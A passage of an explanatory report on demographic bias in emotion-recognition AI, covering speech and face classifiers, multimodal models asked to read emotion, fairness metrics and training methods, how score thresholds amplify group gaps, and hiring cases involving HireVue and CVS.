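| MSP-Podcast | English podcasts | −3 | +2 | +9 |
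| CREMA-D | English, acted | −3 | +9 | +1 |
| IEMOCAP | English, acted | −5 | +7 | +5 |
| MSP-IMPROV | English, acted | −5 | +2 | +2 |

F1 averaged over all emotions was slightly higher for women in most cases, but the average hides gaps in opposite directions for neutral and happy speech. On the sixth collection, NNIME, which contains acted Mandarin speech, the classifiers recognised anger better in men.

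The size of the gap depended far more on the collection used for training than on the pretrained model. Lin, Wu and colleagues averaged the gap over all emotions, ignoring its direction. The average was about 3 points for classifiers trained on IEMOCAP and about 10 for those trained on BIIC-Podcast. Across pretrained models, it ranged only from about 4.9 points for the least biased to 6.3 for the most biased, Modified CPC. The traditional features had the smallest average gap, 2.7 points, but only because the classifiers that used them recognised emotions so poorly.

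The researchers then compared the gaps with the training labels. Where women's recordings had a larger share of an emotion than men's, the classifiers tended to do better on women for that emotion. With wav2vec 2.0, the correlation was 0.96 on CREMA-D but only 0.53 on BIIC-Podcast and 0.46 on MSP-Podcast. These correlations are uncertain because each is based on just one data point per emotion. One model reached a correlation of 1.00 on MSP-IMPROV, but this is weak evidence because that collection has only four emotions.

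F1 also exaggerates the link, because it rises with the share of a group's recordings that have the label. If 10% of men's recordings and 30% of women's are happy, a classifier that finds 60% of the happy ones in each group and mislabels 10% of the others as happy will have an F1 of 0.48 for men and 0.65 for women. Some of the 29-point gap in BIIC-Podcast may come from this effect, and comparing error rates would show how much.

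Other studies differ on whether models do worse for women or men. *EMOVOME* (2024), a paper on a collection of Spanish voice messages, describes two earlier experiments on Spanish speech in which accuracy was lower for women than for men (89.5% against 93.9%, and 91.8% against 97.7%). The first experiment had only four women and four men. The paper also cites a study of MSP-Podcast in which agreement with human ratings of arousal was 0.234 lower for women, a large gap given that one of the better models reaches 0.744 overall. For valence, however, another study found that most pretrained models agreed more closely with human ratings for women.

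Little evidence supports a general claim that voice models work worse for women, or for men, because the direction depends on the emotion, the dataset and the measure. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) examines whether a model that treats genders fairly on one dataset still does so on another. Accuracy also varies between individual speakers. *EMOVOME* found that different pretrained models largely had trouble with the same speakers, so a person with an unusual voice may not get a better result by switching systems.

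### Associations in pretrained speech models

A pretrained speech model may already represent some groups' voices as more similar to pleasant speech before a developer adds any emotion labels, so the labels are not the only possible source of bias.

Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*, devised a test for this, modelled on the Implicit Association Test. A pretrained model converts each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For each recording of a group member, the researchers calculated

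association = average similarity to pleasant recordings − average similarity to unpleasant recordings

and then compared two groups:

effect size = (average association in group X − average association in group Y) ÷ standard deviation of the associations in both groups

The pleasant and unpleasant examples were 120 recordings, about 60 of each, of six white actors aged 19 to 21 speaking emotionally neutral sentences. Listeners had rated the tone of the recordings. The researchers tested 16 models from four families, including wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper.

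| Group closer to pleasant speech | Models, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| US accents, compared with foreign accents | 15 |
| Younger speakers, compared with older | 15 |
| Women, compared with men | 14 |
| European Americans, compared with African Americans | 14 |
| Non-disabled speakers, compared with disabled | 14 |
| Human voices, compared with synthetic | 6 |

Slaughter and colleagues suggest that some groups of speakers express pleasant emotions more often in the training recordings. Pitch could also contribute, since happy speech and women's speech both tend to be higher-pitched.

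To test whether the associations affected emotion scores, the researchers trained each model to predict valence from 1,800 acted recordings and applied it to the same groups. In 66 of 96 comparisons, the group that the pretrained model had placed closer to pleasant speech also received higher predicted valence. In most comparisons, both groups read the same words. The recordings of African American and European American speakers came from interviews instead, but software that scored the transcripts found almost no difference in how positive the words were. Some of the gap in valence may still be real, because two people can read the same paragraph with different amounts of enthusiasm.

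*Emo-bias* repeated the test for gender and reached a different conclusion. The pretrained models that most strongly associated women with pleasant speech did not consistently produce the classifiers with the largest gender gaps. Lin, Wu and colleagues point out that they trained each classifier on at least 4,000 recordings, which gave the labels more chance to override the pretrained model. They also compared the strength of the two biases, whereas Slaughter and colleagues compared only their direction.

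Both results can be true. If about 80% of the associations and 80% of the valence predictions favour the same groups, the two will agree in about 68% of comparisons even when neither influences the other. Slaughter and colleagues observed almost the same agreement, 69%. Voice models therefore often favour the same groups before and after training on emotion, but this is weak evidence that bias in the pretrained model causes the later bias. A developer can't rely on a pretrained model with weak associations to produce a fair classifier.

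### Sex, age and race in one measure

A study that looks only at gender can attribute a gap to gender when it has another cause. If most of the older actors in a collection are men, for example, a gap between men and women may be due to age. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026) propose a measure called Weighted Attribute Fairness that estimates several influences together, in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*.

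They start from the emotion scores instead of the final verdicts. For a recording labelled angry, the error is −ln(anger score), so a score of 0.8 gives an error of 0.22 and a score of 0.2 gives 1.61. For any other recording, the error is −ln(1 − anger score). A second, much smaller model then learns to predict the error for each emotion. In simplified form,

predicted error = a × sex + b × age group + c × race + d × ethnicity + effect of 100 speech features

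Each attribute equals 1 for one group (men, people aged 20 to 35, white people or non-Hispanic people) and −1 for everyone else. The weights a, b, c and d are the fairness scores. A positive weight for sex means more error for men than for women, and a negative weight means the reverse.

Ogunnubi and colleagues applied the measure to HuBERT and WavLM, two pretrained models they had trained further on CREMA-D. HuBERT matched the label for 69% of test recordings and WavLM for 62%.

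| Emotion | Sex, HuBERT | Sex, WavLM | Race, HuBERT | Race, WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.004 | −0.025 | −0.075 | −0.060 |
| Disgust | −0.027 | −0.023 | −0.004 | 0.005 |
| Fear | 0.055 | 0.071 | −0.037 | −0.037 |
| Happiness | 0.140 | 0.180 | −0.023 | −0.041 |
| Neutral | −0.057 | −0.058 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Sadness | −0.068 | −0.073 | 0.039 | 0.045 |

The largest weights were for happiness, where both models made larger errors on men than on women. Men were coded as 1 and women as −1, so a weight of 0.18 means a difference in error of 0.36. A model's error rises by the same amount when it gives the correct emotion a score of 0.49 instead of 0.70. The weights for age and ethnicity were all below 0.08 in size.

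Race had the largest weight for anger in both models, with more error on speakers who were not white. The measure combines false detections of anger in calm speech with failures to detect real anger, so the higher error could come from either. If software checked an employee's voice for anger, the employee would need to know which type of error it was.

*Emo-bias* also used CREMA-D. In both studies, models recognised happiness and fear better in women, and neutral speech and disgust better in men. The results differ for sadness, where women had the higher F1 in *Emo-bias* but the larger error in the other study. One possible reason is that *Emo-bias* used listeners' ratings as labels. If listeners heard sadness more often in women, F1 for women would rise.

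The new measure's main benefit is that it separates overlapping attributes and uses the whole score. On artificial data with known biases, it correlated at 0.82 with the true dependence between attribute and error, compared with 0.59 for equal opportunity. The ordinary false-positive rate did almost as well, at 0.79 in absolute value. Because the new measure adds its weights together, it cannot detect an error that affects only one combination of attributes, such as older Black women.

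The results from CREMA-D are tentative for other reasons. Ogunnubi and colleagues divided the data by recording, apparently without keeping each actor's recordings in the same set, so the models may have been trained on voices that were also used to test them. The 100 speech features may also carry information about sex or race, in which case the weights would understate those influences. The researchers report no margins of error for the weights.

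### Race, dialect and accent

Researchers have measured emotion errors by race or accent much less often than by gender, partly because few datasets record either. The basic sound of the voice seems to vary less by race than by gender. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics*, analysed non-speech sounds from 300 people and found clear differences by gender but similar characteristics across four racial groups. Accent and dialect are therefore the more obvious sources of racial bias in emotion scores. There may be others, because speaker-identification software was up to 12% less accurate for Latino than for White people even on these wordless recordings.

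Most research on accents concerns transcription. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), a fairness audit of ten open speech-model configurations and two commercial models, tests word recognition on accented speech but emotion recognition on separate collections. *Testing Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023) proposes checking emotion models for bias by accent and sex. Until more researchers run such checks, the associations that Slaughter and colleagues found are among the few direct signs that a foreign accent can lower a speaker's predicted valence.

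Transcription errors still matter for products that judge emotion partly from words. Holliday and Reed cite a 2020 study in which five speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Software can assign the wrong emotion to a mistranscribed sentence even if it ignores the sound of the voice.

Emotion models that work from transcripts can also err when the transcript is correct. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion models on tweets with many or few features of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Three African American annotators who speak it labelled the tweets with many such features. SpanEmo, a popular text model, had a false-positive rate for anger of 60% on those tweets and 25% on the rest. Profanity influenced the models' labels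 more than these annotators' labels.

The study tested only text, so its results don't show how a voice model scores a Black speaker's tone. The findings still point to a risk for any voice product that transcribes a conversation and then scores the words. An auditor can separate errors in scoring the voice from errors in scoring the words by having speakers of different dialects read the same sentences, then giving the system only transcripts.

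### Age and language

Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, say that age bias in speech emotion recognition has received particularly little study. They expected a model trained on English podcasts to have trouble with older people and with Danish, and tested it on 12 teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82, all native Danish speakers.

Each person said that it was time to get ready, in English and in Danish, trying to sound happy, sad, angry or calm. The model placed every recording on the scales for valence and arousal. The researchers then measured how far it landed from a target, such as +0.4 for valence and +0.3 for arousal when the speaker was trying to sound happy:

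distance = √((valence − target valence)² + (arousal − target arousal)²)

The study found no significant difference by age or language. With 12 people in each group, though, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so the result is evidence only against very large gaps. The distance it measured also depends on both the model and how well each person acted.

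In *Cross-Lingual Cross-Age Group Adaptation for Low-Resource Elderly Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023), Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues studied English, Mandarin and Cantonese speech from younger and older adults. They concluded that different ages and languages require different speech features, and that a model trained on one language is unsuitable for judging another. Pitch also distinguishes words in tone languages such as Mandarin and Cantonese, so a model trained on English could mistake ordinary speech for emotion.

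Gender gaps may differ by language too. In *Emo-bias*, classifiers trained on either of the two Mandarin collections tended to do better on women's pleasant emotions and men's unpleasant ones, while the English collections showed no common pattern. With only two Mandarin collections, the pattern could come from the language or from how researchers recruited and labelled the speakers.

### Audits of commercial voice products

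Researchers have compared demographic groups in several kinds of commercial voice technology, including speech recognition and speaker identification. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* also covers two general-purpose audio models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, with 11,520 trials each. Among products sold specifically to judge a speaker's tone, the Amazon Halo seems to be the only one with published independent audits by gender or race. Amazon sold this wristband from 2020 to 2023 and promoted it as a way for wearers to learn how they sounded to others. The device described their tone with adjectives and rated its energy and positivity.

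In *Gender Biases in Tone Analysis*, Yeung, Iqbal and colleagues (2023) tested the Halo, which describes a speaker's tone with adjectives. They first checked whether the words spoken affected the result. They had synthetic voices name 122 emotions in an otherwise identical sentence, and about a fifth of those words changed the adjectives. For the main test they therefore used recordings of 12 women and 12 men, all professional actors, who spoke the same two sentences in eight emotions. They played each of the 384 recordings to the Halo five times and got three adjectives each time, or 5,760 in all.

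| Share of the adjectives | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All negative adjectives | 15.2% | 39.9% |
| Confident | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| Knowledgeable | 18.4% | 8.3% |
| Stern | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| Stubborn | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| Angry | 0% | 0.6% |

The gap was widest when the actors expressed disgust: 71% of the Halo's adjectives for men were "confident", "knowledgeable" or "focused", compared with 29% for women. The negative adjectives for women were closer to the intended emotion, so part of the gap came from the Halo missing unpleasant emotions in men. A man might get a flattering report after speaking harshly to someone. But the Halo described men more positively whatever emotion the actors portrayed, so differing accuracy on unpleasant emotions does not explain the whole result.

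The number of adjectives makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they describe only 24 actors and repeated plays of a recording are not independent tests. Yeung and colleagues also had to register each actor with the Halo using a synthetic copy of the actor's voice.

Holliday and Reed tested the Halo by race as well as gender. They recorded 58 people from the US Midwest reading the same three passages. Average energy scores, out of 100, were 47.0 for white men, 46.8 for white women, 46.5 for Black men and 46.4 for Black women. Holliday and Reed describe the racial differences as moderate, at 0.47 standard deviations for men and 0.37 for women, but their reported averages and standard deviations imply only about 0.15 and 0.13. A wearer would hardly notice a difference of half a point, and the differences are statistically significant partly because the tests treated hundreds of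 thousands of measurements from 58 people as independent.

The Halo also described only Black men as "irritated" and only Black women as "condescending", while no adjective was unique to white men. But the counts are hard to interpret. "Interested" appears about 480 times per reading, far more than the number of utterances in a short passage, so the counts seem to refer to individual speech sounds. The 51 uses of "condescending" could all come from one sentence.

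Positivity scores were nearly equal, at 50.4 for women and 50.2 for men. The score was sold as an analysis of tone, but Holliday and Reed suggest that the Halo based it on the words, which were the same for everyone.

*VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial services for accuracy but not for differences between groups. It used 280 acted recordings with seven emotion labels, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Hume AI's speech service matched the label for 38.0% of recordings and a service from Inworld for 28.6%. Hume's service recognised none of the 40 fearful recordings, and Inworld's labelled two thirds of all recordings neutral. Some of these errors may come from translating each vendor's own categories into the seven labels. All the speakers have a General American accent, and the public data do not include their sex, age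 or race, so nobody can use the data to calculate error rates by group.

On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Holliday said she had a paper under review comparing Read AI with the Zoom Revenue Accelerator, two products that give feedback on how people speak in meetings or sales calls. For most commercial products that judge emotion from the voice, no independent researcher seems to have published error rates by gender, race, age or accent. Those rates can't be inferred from research models, because differences in error between groups depend on the training recordings, which vendors rarely disclose.

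## General-purpose models asked to read emotion

A company can now score emotions without buying emotion-recognition software. It can send a photograph or recording to a multimodal model, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, audio or video as well as text, and ask how the person feels. Microsoft dropped its emotion detection feature in 2022, but *FAIR_XAI* (2026) prompted Microsoft's open model Phi-3.5-Vision to assess people's wellbeing.

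### What a prompt changes

A trained emotion classifier has one output for each emotion on its list. A multimodal model instead writes its answer in words or numbers, and the customer's instructions, called the prompt, determine what kind of answer it gives. One customer might ask it to choose from seven emotions, while another might ask for a rating from 1 to 9 or a free description.

Free answers can contain stereotypes that a fixed list of answers would hide. In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) asked four open models to name in one word the emotion a person would feel in a described event. The words they list as unique to one racial group include "threat" and "crime" for Black people and "kindness" and "composure" for White people. Their list does not show how often the models used each word, so some may have appeared only once among more than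 28 million answers.

Error rates are easier to calculate when a model chooses from a fixed list of labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, put these labels in the prompt because models were still weak at recognising expressions without them. Their accuracy figures are therefore for an easier task than answering an open question about how someone feels.

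*Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) found that the wording of a question also significantly changed how likely five open models were to answer yes. The researchers showed the models 5,010 photographs and asked about 100 personality traits in five ways, for example whether the person is snobbish or looks snobbish. This is indirect evidence about reading emotion, because the researchers left out traits that a photograph can show, such as "angry".

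Malik and colleagues also gave each of the five models a bias score from 0 to 100, and all scored 98 or more. The score counts a trait as biased if any of the five wordings produces a statistically significant difference between groups. If the five tests were independent, a model with no bias would score about 23. The models scored far above that, but the score does not measure how large the differences are.

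A multimodal model can also refuse to answer, whereas a classifier scores every face it receives. When Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked for explanations, the models refused more often for Black women. Refusals can distort an audit in the same way as undetected faces, but a refusal is sometimes the best answer. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for fields such as policing and health care, warns that models may infer illness or pain from a face alone.

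An audit of Amazon's Rekognition tests an emotion feature that every customer receives, whereas a multimodal model's emotion scores depend on each customer's prompt and settings. Vendors can also update or withdraw a model, as Licht (2026) points out in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*. An audit of a multimodal model therefore applies only to the version, prompt and settings tested.

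### Tests on faces

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models on 11,072 photographs from four public collections, including RAF-DB and AffectNet. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, at 61.6%. It scored 81.5 out of 100 on happiness but only 48.9 on anger. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right about fewer than a quarter of the faces, mostly because they labeled blurry ones neutral. A model that labels nearly every face neutral rarely mistakes one for angry, but it also misses most distress.

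The trade site AIMultiple tested 12 newer models on 70 photographs, five times each. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most accurate at 67%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 63% and the best GPT-5.6 model at 62%. As a group, the models recognised only 22% of the angry faces. With 70 photographs, the margin of error on the top score is about plus or minus 11 points, and the site found no statistically reliable difference between any two models. The models gave a valid label in 4,195 of 4,200 calls, so they very rarely refused with this prompt.

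Neither test compared demographic groups, but one described in an unpublished draft by Tae, Park and Choi (2026), *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?*, does. The researchers compared how 1,000 people and five models rated the emotions in 1,440 AI-generated faces, a third each Black, Caucasian and Korean. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen3-VL that the researchers ran themselves.

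Generated faces make it easy to balance the groups, but the image generator may draw clearer expressions for one race than for another, and then part of any gap in accuracy would come from the pictures. With 480 faces of each race, a gap of a few percentage points could also easily arise by chance.

*FAIR_XAI* reports a racial gap on a related task, assessing wellbeing. On a laboratory dataset, Phi-3.5-Vision's accuracy differed by 14.9 points between white people and people from minority groups. Assessing wellbeing requires more than naming an expression, so this gap does not measure how often the model misreads a face.

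Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, Gemma 3 12B, LLaVA 13B and MiniCPM-V 8B for stereotypes rather than errors in reading expressions. They combined 2,100 events, such as a friend spreading rumours, with 400 photographs of neutral faces. When the prompt named a person's race and gender without a picture, the models chose anger about 39% more often for Black people than for Asian people. They also chose anger more often for men, and sadness and fear more often for women.

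When the models saw only a photograph, they still attributed anger to Black people most often, but the differences were smaller. The models correctly identified race for 77% of the faces, so failure to recognise race does not fully explain the smaller effect. Among the photographs of Black people, the models attributed the most anger to those with the darkest skin. A customer who mentions race in the prompt, perhaps by pasting in a personnel record, could get more biased answers than one who sends only the photograph.

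*Reading Smiles* (2025) found that model performance on AffectNet photographs also depended on whether the person's teeth were visible. This could produce a performance gap between two groups if people in one smiled with closed lips more often. Tests by age seem rarer than tests by race or gender, even though age bias was the most consistent finding in audits of older products.

### Emotional intensity on video

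In a study first released in December 2025 and revised in April 2026, Licht tested whether multimodal models could rate how intensely a speaker expresses emotion. The models included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview and several versions of Qwen Omni, an open model from Alibaba. They rated two sets of videos. One was RAVDESS, in which actors say sentences such as "Kids are talking by the door" with normal or strong emotion. Ten people rated each RAVDESS clip from 1 to 5. The other set came from debates in the Canadian House of Commons.

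The prompt defined emotional intensity and asked for a whole number. In the comparison by gender, it also included three example clips with their human ratings. Before a model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and Licht used these probabilities to calculate a finer score:

score = Σ (probability of each rating × the rating) ÷ Σ probability of each rating

A model that gives 3 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each scores the clip 3.5. On the acted clips, the best model's scores correlated at 0.715 with the average human rating, close to the reliability of the human ratings. On the debates, the best correlation was only 0.456.

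Licht then separated consistent misjudgement from random error:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average error, so its square measures systematic bias. On the acted clips, systematic bias made up between 9.2% and 52.8% of the average squared error, depending on the model and the speaker's gender. The highest share was for Qwen 3 Omni Instruct on men, where the average error was −0.157 after Licht rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The square of −0.157 is 0.0246, or 52.8% of the average squared error of 0.0467.

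A model that underrated everyone equally could have a high percentage for both genders, so these percentages do not measure gender bias on their own. The gender gap is the average error for women minus the average error for men. A positive gap means the model rates women as more emotional relative to men than human raters do.

| Model | Average error, men | Average error, women | Gap, acted clips | Systematic share, men | Systematic share, women | Gap, debates |
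|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | −0.064 | −0.062 | 0.002 | 14.6% | 16.2% | 0.028 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.074 | −0.063 | 0.011 | 14.2% | 9.2% | 0.034 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | −0.107 | −0.058 | 0.049 | 35.9% | 12.1% | −0.039 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.138 | −0.073 | 0.066 | 47.8% | 17.4% | 0.031 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | −0.157 | −0.077 | 0.080 | 52.8% | 18.9% | 0.024 |

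All five models rated the acted clips too low on average, and four of them clearly underrated men more than women. The largest gap, 0.080, is about a third of a point on the original scale from 1 to 5. Software meant to detect distress could therefore miss it more often in men, and software that penalises emotional speech could penalise women more.

Licht reports a statistically significant gap on the acted clips for every model except Qwen 3 Omni Thinking. But the test compared 120 random resamples of the clips, and drawing more resamples would have made the result look more significant. The test clips also show only 12 actors. In a stricter analysis that accounted for repeated clips of the same actor, only the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni Instruct remained significant.

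The human ratings may be biased too. Raters scored women about 0.055 higher than men for the same sentence, emotion and instructed intensity. The women may have acted more intensely, or the raters may have seen more emotion in them than was there. Licht cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows the true intensity of a performance.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores were about 0.12 higher for women than for men. The raters' gap was 0.055, and the model added 0.066. About half of that 0.12 is bias if the raters were right, and all of it is bias if the men and women acted with equal intensity. Qwen 3 Omni Thinking looks almost unbiased in the table only because it reproduced the raters' gap.

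### Speech with a transcript

Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, tested whether adding a second kind of input makes emotion recognition fairer. They gave five models 3,000 recordings of television dialogue in English, Japanese and German, first as sound alone and then with a correct transcript. They calculated the gender gap by averaging the differences between women and men in true-positive rate, false-positive rate, F1 and accuracy. The table shows F1 as a percentage and the gap in percentage points, over all three languages.

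| Model | F1, sound | F1, with transcript | Gap, sound | Gap, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.89 | 34.62 | 5.51 | 4.44 |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 44.78 | 50.04 | 5.55 | 3.30 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 45.89 | 52.65 | 4.43 | 4.95 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 40.27 | 42.34 | 5.27 | 4.00 |
| Ultravox 0.4 | 27.43 | 32.45 | 1.94 | 4.93 |

Adding the transcript raised F1 for four of the five models but widened the gender gap for two of those four. The effect also depended on the language. For GPT-4o mini Audio, the gap narrowed in English and widened in German and Japanese. With sound alone, Ultravox had the smallest gap because it performed poorly for both genders.

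The gap is an absolute difference, so it does not show whether women or men fared worse. Chance also inflates it. With about 1,500 recordings of each gender, a model that was 50% accurate for both would show an accuracy gap of about 1.5 points on average. The dialogue comes from the series *Friends*, so a few main characters probably account for many of the recordings, and differences between their voices could look like differences between genders.

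An older comparison, *Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms* (Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao, 2022), was more favourable to text. It tested every combination of sound, text and video and found the least bias with text alone, which also accounted for most of the models' accuracy. A customer who wants to limit bias should therefore test the inputs separately before combining them.

Adding a face to a voice can introduce bias even when the sound stays the same. *You Have a Face for Radio* (Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam, 2026) paired 150 recordings with 500 lip-synced faces. On noisy recordings of Indian accents, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 2.73 more words wrong per hundred with Asian men's faces than with White men's. The study measured transcription, so it is only indirect evidence of bias in reading emotion, but an auditor could use the same design to compare emotion scores. *Demographic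 and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) found larger demographic gaps on audio tasks than on image tasks in four models, although none of the tasks involved emotion.

### Training against the largest gap

Pang and colleagues also developed a training method, ERM-MinMaxGAP, and applied it to Qwen2-Audio. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how far a model's answers are from the labels. Their method adds a penalty based on the language with the largest gender gap:

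gap for a language = |average loss for women − average loss for men|

training objective = average loss + λ × (largest gap)²

If the gap is 0.10 in English, 0.05 in German and 0.30 in Japanese, the penalty is λ × 0.09, and training can lower it only by narrowing the Japanese gap. The weight λ starts at 0, so the model can first learn to recognise emotions. The program then regularly measures the gap on separate recordings and adjusts the weight:

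new λ = old λ + 0.5 × (measured gap − 0.02)

It keeps λ between 0 and 10. The penalty therefore gains weight as long as the measured gap is above 0.02.

| Training of Qwen2-Audio | F1, sound | Gap, sound | F1, with transcript | Gap, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on these recordings | 34.89 | 5.51 | 34.62 | 4.44 |
| Ordinary | 47.50 | 4.97 | 56.13 | 3.42 |
| ERM-MinMaxGAP | 51.38 | 4.34 | 57.68 | 3.53 |
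| Penalty with λ fixed at 10 | 29.67 | 2.47 | 30.87 | 2.52 |

Ordinary training produced most of the gain in F1. The gender gap with ERM-MinMaxGAP was 0.63 points smaller than with ordinary training for sound alone, and 0.11 points larger when a transcript was included. Pang and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences this small might not recur in another training run.

For sound alone, the whole reduction came from the true-positive rate, where the gap fell from 11.28 to 6.38 points. The gaps in the false-positive rate, F1 and accuracy all grew slightly. The method therefore made the model detect emotions that were present more evenly across groups, but it did not even out false labels such as anger. Fixing λ at 10 cut the average gap to about 2.5 points, but F1 fell below that of the original model.

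## How a biased score becomes a harmful decision

What happens to a job applicant or an employee depends on both the gaps that researchers measure in models and how the customer uses the scores. Some common ways of using scores turn a small difference between groups into a large one.

### Thresholds and averages

Suppose a system scores anger in two groups of people who are equally angry. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, but the average is 0.3 standard deviations higher in group B than in group A. This shift is modest, since a randomly chosen person from B would score higher than a randomly chosen person from A only 58% of the time.

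The customer flags everyone above a threshold t, measured in standard deviations above group A's average:

share of A flagged = 1 − Φ(t)

share of B flagged = 1 − Φ(t − 0.3)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A threshold that flags 5% of group A flags 8.9% of group B. One that flags 1% of A flags 2.1% of B, and one that flags 0.1% of A flags 0.26% of B. The ratio between the groups grows as the threshold rises, from 1.8 to 2.6, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster the further it is from the centre. The gap in percentage points shrinks at the same time, from 3.9 to 0.16. An auditor who reported only that gap would conclude that a stricter threshold had almost solved the problem.

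Many employers average a person's scores because a single one is unreliable. Averaging n independent scores divides the noise by √n but leaves the shift as it was, so

shift relative to noise = 0.3 × √n

The table is based on two assumptions: people differ only by random noise and the group shift, and the employer resets the threshold each time to flag the same share of group A.

| Scores averaged per person | Share of B flagged when 5% of A are | Share of B flagged when 1% of A are |
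|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 4.2% |
| 25 | 44.2% | 20.4% |
| 100 | 91.2% | 75.0% |

Averaging 25 scores per person reduces random noise but leaves the bias in place, so the 5% threshold flags about 44% of group B, although nobody in B is angrier than anyone in A.

Real employees also differ from one another in lasting ways, which makes the effect smaller. If these differences accounted for half of the variation in single scores, averaging 25 scores would flag about 11% of group B. That is still more than a single score would flag, and collecting more recordings would not reduce it.

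Ranking people has a similar effect. Suppose an employer has 1,000 workers in each group and reviews the 100 with the highest anger scores. If it ranks them on one score each, about 65 of the 100 will come from group B. If it ranks them on each worker's average over 25 scores, and people again differ only by noise and the shift, about 97 will come from group B.

### What counts as evidence of harm

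These calculations show what could happen, but evidence of actual harm varies in strength. In a documented harm, a record such as a court finding connects a score to a decision that hurt someone. A complaint is an allegation by the person affected or someone acting for them. In a journalistic test, a reporter tries a product and publishes the result. A stated risk is a warning about what might happen.

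People sometimes count researchers' audits as harms, although audits are tests. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 454* lists Black people as allegedly harmed based on Rhue's audit, which tested scores but didn't examine any decisions based on them.

None of the cases below is a documented harm from a biased emotion score, and none is a journalistic test.

### Job interviews

HireVue sells software that records job applicants answering a fixed set of questions and can score their answers. By early 2021, its platform had hosted more than 19 million interviews for over 700 customers (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). For some years, the scores were based partly on applicants' facial expressions, and HireVue claimed to measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the US Federal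 Trade Commission in 2019. EPIC (2021) argued that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces. Its chief data scientist wrote in *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021) that for most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did. According to figures she gave for *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue's chief executive said this small gain did not outweigh the concerns about bias.

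This evidence is useful because it comes from a company that had a commercial reason to find the opposite. But an input that adds little to accuracy can still affect who gets a job, because many applicants near a cut-off have almost the same score. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups compete for 10 places, and group B's scores are shifted down by 0.3 standard deviations. On average, group A will get 6.5 places and group B will get 3.5.

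Differences between groups can remain after a system stops analyzing faces. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing to examine one of its assessments for people starting their careers. The firm concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". According to Kahn, it also advised the company to investigate how the system treats different accents. Minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, which the system found hard to score, so it sent a disproportionate number of their interviews to human reviewers. HireVue later dropped audio analysis too, and told The Boston Globe (2023) that it scored only the transcribed answers.

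Brendan Baker went to court after the pharmacy chain CVS rejected him for a supply chain job he had applied for in about January 2021. In the *Second Amended Complaint*, he alleged that his HireVue interview was a lie detector test and that CVS had not given him the notice that Massachusetts law requires. He also said in his suit that HireVue's software analysed facial expressions, eye contact and tone of voice with technology from Affectiva. HireVue says it discontinued facial analysis in March 2020, months before Baker applied. Zuloaga said the company removed the feature from its new assessment models, so one possible explanation is that older models stayed in use for a time.

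CVS reached a tentative settlement in July 2024, HR Dive reported. The complaint concerned lie detection and a lack of notice. The case did not establish that the software misread Baker, or that it misreads one group more than another.

Other vendors kept scoring faces after HireVue stopped. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes how Airtame, a technology company with about 100 employees, used software from the Munich company Retorio. Applicants recorded 60-second answers to two or three questions. The software analysed their faces, voices and words, rated them on five personality traits, and gave recruiters a ranked list. Mark Gray, who ran hiring there, shared a chart in which the job performance of several new salespeople tracked their personality scores. The chart covered only a few people, all of whom had been hired, so it cannot show whether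 the software wrongly rejected anyone or did so more often in one group.

### Call centres

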